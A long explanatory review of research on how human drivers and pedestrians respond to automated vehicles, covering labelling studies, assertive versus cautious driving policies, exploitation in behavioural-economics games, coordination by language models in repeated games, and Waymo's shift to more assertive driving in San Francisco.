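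Other studies of labels disagree. The Dutch researchers cite a 2019 German simulator study in which 17 people under time pressure were more likely to take a gap at a junction in front of an automated car, and a 2020 simulator study of motorway driving that found no difference when the automated car carried a visible mark. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reports the first results of experiments in Chemnitz, Germany, in which pedestrians met a shuttle that appeared to drive itself, to have a human driver or to be under remote control. How the shuttle appeared to be controlled made no significant difference to how pedestrians experienced the encounter. The results do not include sample sizes, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

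These findings may be compatible. People have most reason to respond to a label when they want to go first and need the other vehicle to brake, as in the German junction study and parts of the Dutch test. A pedestrian rating how comfortable an encounter felt has less reason to care who is driving.

### Different driving without a label

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, did the reverse of the Dutch test. They paired 20 people in linked virtual-reality simulators, where one car had to merge from a ramp onto a highway and the other was already on it. The researchers told participants they would meet only each other, but software drove the other car in half of each person's trials.

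The software was a version of the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which predicts how the human driver will respond to each plan and chooses the one with the best result for the car. The original user study had only eight participants, who saw the road from above. In the newer experiment, people sat in a virtual car and had to look over at their opponent.

By the usual measures, the planner did almost as well as a person. About 3% of merges involving the planner ended in a collision, compared with about 1% of merges between two people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The highway car usually stayed in front whether the planner or a person was driving it, but people coming from the ramp got ahead of the planner less often than they got ahead of another person.

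Measures of the drivers' experience were less favourable. Drivers spent longer looking at the software's car, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as extra effort to work out what it would do. Those merging from the ramp also felt safe less often by the end of the manoeuvre. Each car had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 participants said afterwards that cars of different colours drove differently. Some described the software's cars as aggressive or reckless, and one said the green car couldn't decide whether to accelerate or stop.

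Of the participants who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious and left more room or let the other car go first. Five tried to get ahead so that the other car's behaviour wouldn't affect them. A planner that learned only the average response would miss this split, and an assertive move that works on a cautious driver could start a race with one who tries to get ahead.

The experiment shows that people can notice unusual driving without a label, but not that they noticed assertiveness itself. Scarì and colleagues had to adjust the planner's weights for the new simulator, and one participant reported that the simulator's cars skidded and crashed, so people may have been reacting to a poorly tuned car. The headsets also showed no mirrors, which made checking on the other car harder than it would be on a road.

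### When both the label and the driving change

The Dutch test varied only the label, and the merging experiment varied the driving without any label, so neither can show which matters more. In a University of Padua simulator experiment with 160 drivers, Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues varied both (*Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, 2025). Participants drove 12 kilometres of straight motorway in moderate traffic, in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the other vehicles were automated. The automated cars drove either cautiously or aggressively, and drivers either could or couldn't recognise them.

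Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi analysed how closely participants followed the vehicle ahead. The table shows how much the average time headway fell compared with traffic without automated cars.

| Share of automated cars | Cautious cars | Aggressive cars |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| 75% | 17.3% | 13.2% |

A driver who normally left a 1.5-second gap to the vehicle ahead would leave about 1.24 seconds in traffic with 75% cautious automated cars. Headways fell with both driving styles, but fell further around cautious cars once at least half the traffic was automated. Drivers also matched the speed of the vehicle ahead 4.5% to 6.2% more steadily, regardless of how the automated cars looked or drove. In the study's statistical model, being able to recognise the automated cars had an effect by changing how stressed or comfortable drivers felt.

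Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a direct comparison, and it shows that driving style clearly affects how closely people follow. It doesn't show that style matters more than the label when two drivers compete for the same space. It also conflicts with the Dutch test, where the label made no difference to following. That test used a single car at a nearly constant speed, and its GPS positions were accurate only to about 4 metres, so it could easily have missed a change of one or two tenths of a second.

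Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues also used the drivers' data to calibrate a traffic simulation. As the share of automated cars rose, the speed difference between simulated human drivers and the vehicle ahead grew if the automated cars were cautious and shrank if they were aggressive. Lane changes showed a similar trend. If real drivers did the same, cautious cars would face more cut-ins, but this result comes from a simulation, not from observed lane changes.

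### Always yielding, never yielding and responding

Cautious and aggressive automated cars can both follow a fixed policy, whereas human drivers usually adjust to each other. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference matters to the other driver. Fifty New York drivers each met an automated car 12 times at a virtual junction with yield signs on both approaches. The car matched its speed to the driver's so that both arrived at about the same time, then followed one of three policies.

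The never-yielding car drove straight through. The always-yielding car slowed down, kept a low, steady speed up to the edge of the junction and then went on. The third car, called contingent, adjusted its driving to what the other driver did. It used a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers to decide whether to cross. If the decision was no, it kept slowing and checked again until the decision changed. All three cars looked the same, and participants met them in random order.

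After each encounter, participants rated their hesitation, relaxation and stress on five-point scales. The table shows how the contingent car compared with the other two.

| Rating | Compared with always yielding | Compared with never yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 0.39 lower | No clear difference |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |

People found the never-yielding car the most stressful, but it didn't make them hesitate. Twenty called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. A few liked that its intention was obvious, because they knew at once to wait. So an assertive car can be easy to read but still unpleasant to meet, and a company that measured only hesitation would miss the stress it causes.

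The always-yielding car caused the most hesitation, probably because it kept creeping forward and participants couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them or about to cross. One participant called it pushy. The experiment is therefore evidence against slowing down ambiguously, and a car that stopped well back from the junction might have done much better.

The contingent car's advantage also has more than one possible cause, because the car responded to the other driver and did so in a way copied from people. Participants rated its behaviour as more like real traffic, at 8.27 out of 10, compared with 7.41 for the never-yielding car and 7.30 for the always-yielding one. Yang and colleagues would need to test a car that responds in an unfamiliar way to find out whether responsiveness helps by itself.

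### Who went first

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how people drove in the same experiment. Under New York's rules, when two cars arrive at such a junction together, the car on the right has the right of way. The table totals their counts of encounters in which the human driver went first. In the row marked "Unclear", both cars turned left from opposite directions and neither had clear priority.

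| Right of way | Always yielding | Contingent | Never yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 54 of 75 (72%) | 34 of 75 (45%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Human driver | 61 of 75 (81%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |
| Unclear | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| All encounters | 151 of 199 (76%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | 10 of 195 (5%) |

The never-yielding car went first in 70 of the 74 encounters in which the human driver had the right of way. Nearly all the drivers yielded once it was clear that the car wouldn't stop, so it didn't need to predict who would yield. A real car that did this would be exploiting other drivers.

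People also went first 72% of the time when the always-yielding car had the right of way, compared with 45% when the contingent car did. They couldn't tell the cars apart on approach, so they were probably responding to a car that had visibly slowed down for them, an offer human drivers often accept from each other. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that they had learned to exploit the always-yielding car.

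Even the always-yielding car ended up going first in almost a quarter of encounters. Some of the people who met it were too unsure to move. Always giving way therefore doesn't guarantee that the other side gets to go, and both can end up waiting. One participant said the car reminded them of encounters with Waymo's cars at junctions in San Francisco, where both sides had stopped and waited for up to 30 seconds.

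Few participants seemed to know the rule about the car on the right. When Yang and colleagues asked what decides who should yield, 46 of the 50 mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned where the other car was turning and only 4 mentioned the rule. Yet the outcomes often matched it. When both cars were going straight, people went ahead of the contingent car in 19 of 25 encounters when they were on the right and in 7 of 25 when the contingent car was on the right. Participants may follow the rule without thinking about it, or the network may have learned it from the drivers it imitated. Geometry could also explain the pattern, because the car on the right has less of the junction to cross before the paths meet.

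Broaddus and colleagues then estimated what they call a response map, which predicts how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from the recent positions of both cars:

$$u_H(t)=w_H^{\top}x_H(t)+w_A^{\top}x_A(t)+b$$

The driver's acceleration, *u*_H, is on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean braking. The terms *x*_H and *x*_A hold the positions of the human-driven and automated cars over a 3-second period that ends half a second before that acceleration, to allow for the driver's reaction time. The researchers fitted the weights *w*_H and *w*_A and the constant *b* to recorded encounters, with a separate map for each combination of policy, junction layout and order of crossing.

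In 19 of the 31 maps, drivers behaved roughly as expected, braking as the automated car came near and accelerating once their path was clear. In some layouts, drivers responded differently depending on the automated car's policy. In one where the automated car crossed first and both cars turned left, drivers braked for the contingent and always-yielding cars but accelerated behind the never-yielding car, because it would soon be out of the way.

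The false starts are more worrying because, on a real road, two cars that both start to move and then both stop end up closer together. When an always-yielding car came from the opposite direction and eventually went first, drivers accelerated early, then braked and waited, then accelerated again. This fits what people said about not knowing whether to go.

The maps are more useful for describing drivers than for predicting them. Broaddus and colleagues considered the fit good partly because every map had a mean squared error below 1, out of a maximum of 4. But a formula that always predicted zero acceleration could never have an error above 1 on this scale, so the threshold is easy to meet. They also grouped encounters by who crossed first, which depends partly on how the driver responded. The false-start pattern comes from only 13 encounters, all chosen because the driver ended up waiting.

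### Late yielding to an aggressive car

In *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (2025), Zhang, Wu and Mubbala looked for exploitation more directly by varying the automated car's driving style in simulator scenarios based on game theory. People were more likely to exploit conservative cars, as the models of the game of chicken predict. Aggressive human drivers also cooperated less.

More unexpectedly, people responded to aggressive cars in parallel encounters, where two cars travel alongside each other, more passively but also in a riskier way, with shorter times to collision and harder sideways deceleration. They may have given way late. Suppose two cars are 20 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second. A driver who gives way at once has 4 seconds to spare, but one who first waits 2 seconds to see whether the other car will back down has only 2. A study that recorded only who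 went first would count both drivers as yielding.

If engineers see that people give way more often to a car with a more assertive setting, they may conclude that the setting works. They would also need to check how late people gave way and how hard they had to brake or swerve, because an aggressive car could go first in nearly every encounter while using up the time and space that prevent crashes.

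Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers insisted on their right of way more often in head-on encounters. A planner trained mainly on merges could therefore overestimate how often drivers will give way when two cars meet head-on on a narrow street.

People also differ in how they adapt to cautious cars. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* measured how often 36 people in a driving simulator turned left without yielding as the share of defensive automated cars rose. The effect depended on whether a participant's own driving style was aggressive, moderate or defensive. A fleet could therefore meet little exploitation on average but still lose priority repeatedly to a small group of drivers.

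### Motion as a signal of intent

Drivers can't see each other's plans, so they infer them from movement. In Siebinga's linked-simulator experiments, starting speeds and positions mostly decided who merged first. During these merges, drivers held one level of acceleration for a while and then switched to another, rather than adjusting the pedals continuously.

Siebinga built a model of merging around this habit. Each simulated driver watches the other car's movement to form a belief about where it will go. The driver keeps to a plan until the risk of a collision passes a personal threshold, and only then looks for a new plan that is good enough. The model reproduces who goes first, how much room the drivers leave, and misunderstandings in which both drivers start with the same move, such as slowing down for each other.

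If people do drive like this, an automated car should be careful about inferring another driver's intention from a steady speed. A driver who hasn't slowed down may have decided not to yield, or may not yet feel enough risk to change speed. Predictions about yielding become reliable late partly because some drivers don't decide until then. Siebinga also tested a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind the 2016 planner, on recordings from a German motorway and found that it generalised poorly.

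A car's movement is also a signal. Scarì and colleagues cite 2017 research in which road users interpreted early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as deliberate messages. The always-yielding car in New York did two of these, slowing early and then creeping forward.

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested light signals at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus. Thirty-two people walked out in front of a real automated car, which had a backup driver who didn't intervene. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, but participants didn't know it would. It began braking either 40 metres before its stopping point, at 0.86 m/s², or 20 metres before, at 1.73 m/s². In some runs, a strip of lights on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake.

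The table shows how many of the 32 people had either "a lot of" or "total" confidence that the car would stop for them.

| | No light | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Early, gentle braking | 15 | 26 |
| Late, harder braking | 10 | 17 |

People said the light made them feel more confident, whether the car braked early or late. Early braking led people to step into the car's lane while the car was further away, and adding the light made them step out earlier still. With late braking, the light didn't make them cross any sooner. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people see in the car's movement matters more than the light's signal.

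Timing may also explain part of this result. The light turned green only when braking began, so a car that braked late also signalled late. At 30 km/h, the car took about 2.4 seconds to get from 40 metres to 20, and during that time a car that would brake late looked exactly like one that wouldn't stop. The researchers could have separated the effect of the light from that of the braking by turning the light green at 40 metres in both cases.

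Preliminary results from Chemnitz also suggest that pedestrians' experience depends on more than whether a car stops. In the braking experiment there, how the shuttle slowed down and where it stopped both had a substantial effect, according to idw. In the other experiment, people felt slightly less safe and comfortable when the shuttle approached faster, but they found the encounter more efficient.

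A car that signals early by slowing down can lose its priority. If it slows clearly at 40 metres, a pedestrian who had planned to wait may go first, even when the car has the right of way and would have got through safely. If the car instead holds its speed so that it can go first, the pedestrian may not be able to tell whether it is committed to going or hasn't seen them.

### Without danger and within an hour

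People crash much more often in simulators than on real roads. In the merging experiment, about 1 in 100 merges between two people ended in a collision, a far higher rate than on any real motorway. Participants may have taken more risks because a crash couldn't hurt them, or they may have lacked cues that a real road provides. Either way, a company shouldn't use the collision rates or the share of people who yielded to predict what would happen on a street.

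It isn't clear which way the lack of danger distorts the results. People who can't be hurt may be more willing to push in front of a cautious car and less willing to give way to an aggressive one. But in the virtual-reality experiment with pedestrians described earlier, people behaved as if avoiding a collision were worth almost any delay. Comparing two policies in the same simulator is more trustworthy, as long as the lack of danger affects both about equally.

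The main danger for an assertive car is the rare driver who doesn't respond, and small experiments are bad at finding such drivers. If everyone yields in 200 encounters, the true rate of failure could still be as high as 1.5%. Some experiments also exclude the drivers who matter most. In the study by Yang and colleagues, participants did not report noticing the other car in 56 of 600 encounters (9%), including 18 of the 200 with the never-yielding car. The researchers left these encounters out of the ratings, which is reasonable for studying how an encounter felt, but a driver who hasn't noticed the car is the most important case when the car relies on people to brake. Virtual reality may make it easier to overlook a car, so the 9% rate can't be assumed to hold on real roads.

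Most participants were also young or unusually well educated. The average age was about 26 in Padua and in the merging experiment, and 27 in New York. All 18 drivers in the Dutch test were men, and 12 had a master's degree or a doctorate. In Padua and New York, about one recruit in ten dropped out because of motion sickness.

An hour is also too short to show what people would learn from meeting the same cars every day. In the Dutch test, drivers who slowed down and followed the marked car before overtaking it pulled back in sooner over successive runs. Drivers who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend. So at least some drivers were still changing their behaviour when the test ended, after six encounters with the marked car.

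## Laboratory games between people and machines

Even in a simulator, researchers can't be sure what a driver wants. Someone who pulls out in front of an automated car may be in a hurry, trust its brakes or have misjudged its speed. Behavioural economists avoid this problem by having people play a short game for money, with the payoffs shown on the screen. They tell some players that their partner is a person and others that it is a machine. If the partner plays the same way in both conditions, a difference in how people play should come from what they think of the partner.

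### Expecting cooperation without returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments of this kind, with nearly 2,000 participants. Each person played one game against either another participant or an AI agent that the researchers had programmed to imitate how people had played.

In one experiment, 204 people played chicken, with both players choosing at the same time. Each point was worth 2 cents, and the table shows the participant's points first. "Yield" and "go" are driving terms for the cooperative and selfish choices, which participants saw only as neutral symbols.

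| | Partner yields | Partner goes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Participant goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the partner yields with probability *p*, going earns 100*p* points on average and yielding earns 20 + 50*p*, so going earns more when *p* is above 0.4. Participants expected more cooperation than that, with 67% predicting that a person would yield and 70% predicting that the machine would. But 69% of participants yielded to a person and only 56% to the machine.

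This difference also makes the worst outcome, in which both players go, more common. At these rates, it would happen in about 9% of games between two people and 14% of games between a person and the machine, even though the machine is no more aggressive than a person.

The other games help to explain why people treated the machine differently.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the machine |
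|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. In the Trust game, the first player takes a risk by cooperating, and the second can either split the gains equally or keep everything. The machine fared worst when people played second, already knowing that it had cooperated. The Stag Hunt is evidence against the possible explanation that participants wanted to beat the machine. In that game, a player who is selfish towards a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating, and people cooperated with the machine about as often as with a person.

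These results point to a different cause of exploitation from the models by Millard-Ball and Song, in which people push in because they are more confident that an automated car will stop. Karpus and colleagues' participants expected about the same of human and machine partners but were less considerate towards the machine. In the Reciprocity game, they also felt less guilty about exploiting it. A company could make people less sure that its cars will yield, but that wouldn't make them feel any worse about pushing in.

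The researchers had told participants that the AI was being developed to reason somewhat like a human, which may have raised their expectations. But when later experiments dropped this description, people still didn't expect the machine to be less cooperative.

The evidence is weakest for chicken, the game most like an encounter on the road. The difference there was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. When another 214 people played chicken against a machine during the COVID-19 pandemic, more of them cooperated. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to people exploiting the machine less and partly to their being more cautious and cooperative in general. People still exploited the machine in the Trust game.

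People may also treat a machine better once it has made and kept a promise. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated over repeated rounds with a partner that proposed cooperation and stuck to it, whether the partner was a person or an AI. An automated car usually meets a driver for only a few seconds, which leaves little time to make promises.

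### Whether the result holds in other countries

The participants in the original games were in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared their choices with those of 604 of the original participants.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with the machine | Japan, with a person | Japan, with the machine |
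|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited the machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Guilt may explain the Japanese players' restraint, but the researchers point out that they found only a correlation.

Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent in Japan, which is a stronger claim than their data support. When they combined the two games, counting only those Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 61% of the Japanese players cooperated with the machine and 69% with a person. The difference wasn't significant, but by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States,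 though it comes mainly from the Trust game. The Japanese players also took part later, during the pandemic, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since the machine still fared badly when the researchers repeated the Trust game during the pandemic.

The researchers suggest that robotaxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York, because their success depends on other road users cooperating with them. They didn't test the game of Chicken in Japan, so this is a guess, but it gives companies a reason to check a policy before using it in another country. If a company made its cars more assertive because American drivers were exploiting them, the same cars in Tokyo might take priority from people who would have treated them fairly. Nationality is also a crude guide to how any one driver will behave, since a third of the Americans who could have kept everything in the Trust game still shared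 it with the machine.

### When the car prevents the crash

Machines can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this by having 300 people play chicken in pairs, driving toy-sized robot cars over the internet. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road. Drivers could leave the road to let the other car pass, but this cut their speed by 75%. They earned up to $1.50 in each round, depending on how quickly they arrived, and nothing if they crashed. Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns giving way.

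One group of pairs drove without assistance. A second had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle but left the driver to decide what to do next. A third had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment, and a fourth had both systems. Half the pairs in each group could send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

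| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to work out who should go. Without messages, the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way rose from 34.6% to 48.6%, although the increase in turn-taking was not statistically significant. With automatic steering, that share fell to 4.7%, and drivers approached each other faster. Even when one driver swerved early, it was often too late for the other to benefit.

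The payoffs explain much of this. Let *b* be the reward for driving straight through, *c* the cost of swerving by hand and *c*\* the cost of an automatic swerve. If the other driver goes straight, the results are

$$U_{\text{swerve}}=b-c,\qquad U_{\text{straight}}=\begin{cases}0&\text{without automatic steering}\\b-c^*&\text{with automatic steering}\end{cases}$$

Suppose *b* is $1, *c* is 40 cents and *c*\* is 30 cents. With automatic steering, if both drivers go straight, each earns 70 cents, whereas a driver who swerved by hand would earn 60. If only one driver swerves, the one who goes straight earns the full dollar. Going straight is therefore better in any given round, whatever the other driver does, even though taking turns would earn each driver 80 cents on average.

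In the experiment, the loss of turn-taking didn't cost the drivers money. Those with automatic steering and messages earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 for unassisted drivers with messages. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than the pairs who successfully took turns.

But payoffs can't be the whole explanation. When the cars had both systems, an automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so drivers could earn the most by taking turns. They still rarely did, and they sent messages 17.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for unassisted drivers. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers who know they can't crash head-on stop seeing the encounter as a problem they have to solve together.

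Shirado and colleagues also measured each driver's social value orientation, the angle that Schwarting and colleagues used to describe how selfish a driver is. Drivers acted almost purely in their own interest in 13.6% of rounds without assistance and 79.3% with automatic steering. The researchers assigned the equipment at random, so differences in character can't explain the increase. A planner that treats the angle as a fixed trait could therefore make wrong predictions about the same driver in a different car. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the researchers didn't count an automatic swerve as a favour to the other driver.

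In another 15 pairs, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds, and the drivers didn't start giving way noticeably more often. This suggests that the habit persists, but with so few pairs and only five more rounds, the researchers could easily have missed a partial recovery.

Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment, but on the road a human driver may meet an automated car that is certain to avoid a crash when the human's own car is not. The human would then have even less reason to give way, because only the automated car would leave the road and the human could drive straight through.

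### Whether language models take turns

Researchers have also tested whether language models can settle conflicts of this kind. They often use Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. On a narrow street, the options would be "the red car goes first" and "the blue car goes first". People who play repeatedly often end up alternating between the two.

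In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between two options. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program scored 35. Both would have scored 85 if GPT-4 had alternated in step with the program.

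When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't use this knowledge when choosing its own moves. When they told it to make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate from the sixth round, according to an earlier version of the paper (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). The same instruction helped it coordinate with human players, who also became more likely to think they were playing a person. An agent may therefore predict people accurately and still insist on going first.

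Models newer than GPT-4 vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet models coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the game, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B models mostly did not. A high score doesn't show that a pair took turns, since two models also coordinate perfectly if one always gives in. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages between models improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to worsen it in Battle of the Sexes.

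Models can also alternate their choices without taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of Qwen models played ten rounds of Snowdrift, another name for chicken. Both models switched their choice every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 88% of those pairs they switched in step, so both went in one round, which on a road would be a crash, and both yielded in the next. They alternated just as regularly in a game called Harmony, which has no conflict to resolve, so this looks more like a default pattern than an attempt to be fair. Two copies of one model given the same history probably need some difference between them, such as which one is on the right, to decide who goes first.

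Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including several released in early 2026, on 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination, but their rates of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The rates also changed a great deal between versions, falling, for example, from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A company that replaced the model behind an agent could therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats people.

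More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more considerate. Li and Shirado found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning models cooperated less in social dilemmas, and that groups with more of them earned less overall. This is consistent with GPT-4's improvement, because a player in Battle of the Sexes gains by matching a partner's move, while a player who thinks through the Prisoner's Dilemma will see that being selfish earns more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that models vary in strategic skill and that extra information in the prompt can change their behaviour fairly easily.

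These games are weak evidence of how current automated cars drive. The models are given a payoff table and pick one of two options, while a car's planner has to infer other drivers' intentions from their movements and can revise its decision as they approach.

### What changes on the road

The largest difference between the laboratory and the road is how bad a mistake is. In Karpus and colleagues' game of chicken, a player who went when the partner also went earned 40 cents less than by yielding, and going was the better choice if the partner yielded more than 40% of the time. In the earlier example where a crash was 100 times as bad as waiting, going was better only if the other side yielded more than 99% of the time. A person who believes there is a 70% chance that the machine will yield should therefore go in the laboratory and wait on the road. The laboratory results are more likely to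 carry over to slow encounters, such as Karpus and colleagues' example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both push on, they only have to stop and lose some time.

Physical surroundings may also make people more considerate than a screen does. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared robot cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs of participants and found that people communicated and reciprocated more in the realistic setting. But automatic steering made them more self-interested, which outweighed the effect of realism.

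The games also had no traffic law. Neither player in chicken had the right of way, so a selfish choice broke no rule. On the road, a driver who forces an automated car to give up its priority may be fined, and the car's cameras may have recorded the incident. This should discourage some exploitation, but offers little protection where custom rather than law decides who goes first, such as when a car wants to join a queue from a side street. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets automated cars in, they will cause traffic jams.

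A robotaxi may also have a passenger, who loses time when someone pushes in. In most of the games, nobody benefited from the machine's points. In some of the 2021 experiments, the machine earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution is easier to ignore than a passenger, and Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another human. Drivers might therefore let in a robotaxi with a visible passenger and cut off an empty one, even if both cars drive the same way.

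## What robotaxis have done on public streets

In early 2023, a common complaint about robotaxis in San Francisco was that they stopped unnecessarily. Fortune (2023) reproduced a post about six Cruise cars that stood at a junction for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road, while traffic came to a standstill. By late 2025, residents were describing Waymo's cars as pushy. Public streets involve real danger, unlike simulators and laboratory games, and people there can meet the same cars every day. But nobody controls which people meet which cars, and most of what outsiders know comes from videos, crash reports and recalls.

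### Offers that the cars missed

Companies reveal little about how their self-driving cars deal with other road users, so Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seats. The cars had particular trouble telling when to give way and when somebody was giving way to them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

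In one video, a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slowed as it approached, and both adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving too. They jumped back onto the pavement, and the person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

A human driver would probably have nodded and driven on. The family must have thought the car had stopped to let them go first instead, so they went just as it started to move. Drivers made the same kind of false start in front of the always-yielding car in the New York simulator, but that wasted time, whereas here people were standing in front of a real car.

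Enthusiasts choose what to upload, so the videos are better evidence of how these misunderstandings develop than of how often they happen. They do suggest that minor things could trigger one. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by halting. Some halted because another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop, or because a traffic cone was slightly out of place. People resolve such situations with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown and other colleagues have proposed that automated cars use their motion instead. They list five elements (gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping) that a car can combine to make an offer, accept one or show urgency.

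Self-driving cars still hesitated in 2026. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that reach a four-way junction, stop and take a very long time to decide. When they set off, another car sometimes sets off at the same moment, and the self-driving car stops again. Hannah Pelikan, who films people's encounters with self-driving shuttles, adds that stopping isn't always the safe option, and that a vehicle should speed up quickly and use the space when people are making room for it.

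This is a good argument for moving promptly once people have given way, which people could easily mistake for assertiveness. The family had already given way when they waved, so the car didn't have to guess whether they would. In the earlier merging example, a car that moved ahead only of drivers who had already slowed down would almost never have needed anyone to brake further. A company could fix many of its cars' hesitations this way without making them push into any more gaps.

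### Waymo's change of style

Waymo product director Chris Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company wanted "confidently assertive" cars. He said the change was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and argued that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. A passive car can block a street even when everyone around it is considerate. The newspaper compared the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick's reason was traffic flow, not exploitation.

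Only some of the behavior that residents and the newspaper's reporter described was assertive, in the sense that the robotaxis relied on someone else to give way.

| What people reported | Who would have had to give way |
|---|---|
| Two Waymos changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel | A driver close behind in the new lane, if there was one |
| A Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn | Cross traffic whose turn it was |
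| A Waymo accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front | Nobody, provided the pedestrian kept walking |
| A Waymo changed lanes without signalling | Drivers in the next lane, with less warning than usual |
| A Waymo slowed at a stop sign but didn't quite stop | Anyone who was crossing |

The four-way stop is the clearest case. Cross traffic had to wait for the neighbouring car anyway, so the Waymo may have delayed the other drivers very little, but it took a turn that belonged to one of them. The pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, concluded that Waymo had changed the programming to be more aggressive. He was right, though a cautious car might also have moved off once he was clear of it. The risk of moving off then is that a pedestrian turns back, as the family in the video did.

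Passengers gain from the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, avoided taking them downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Jeffries now takes them there, although they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a human driver would. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, but also doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when it is safe to roll through.

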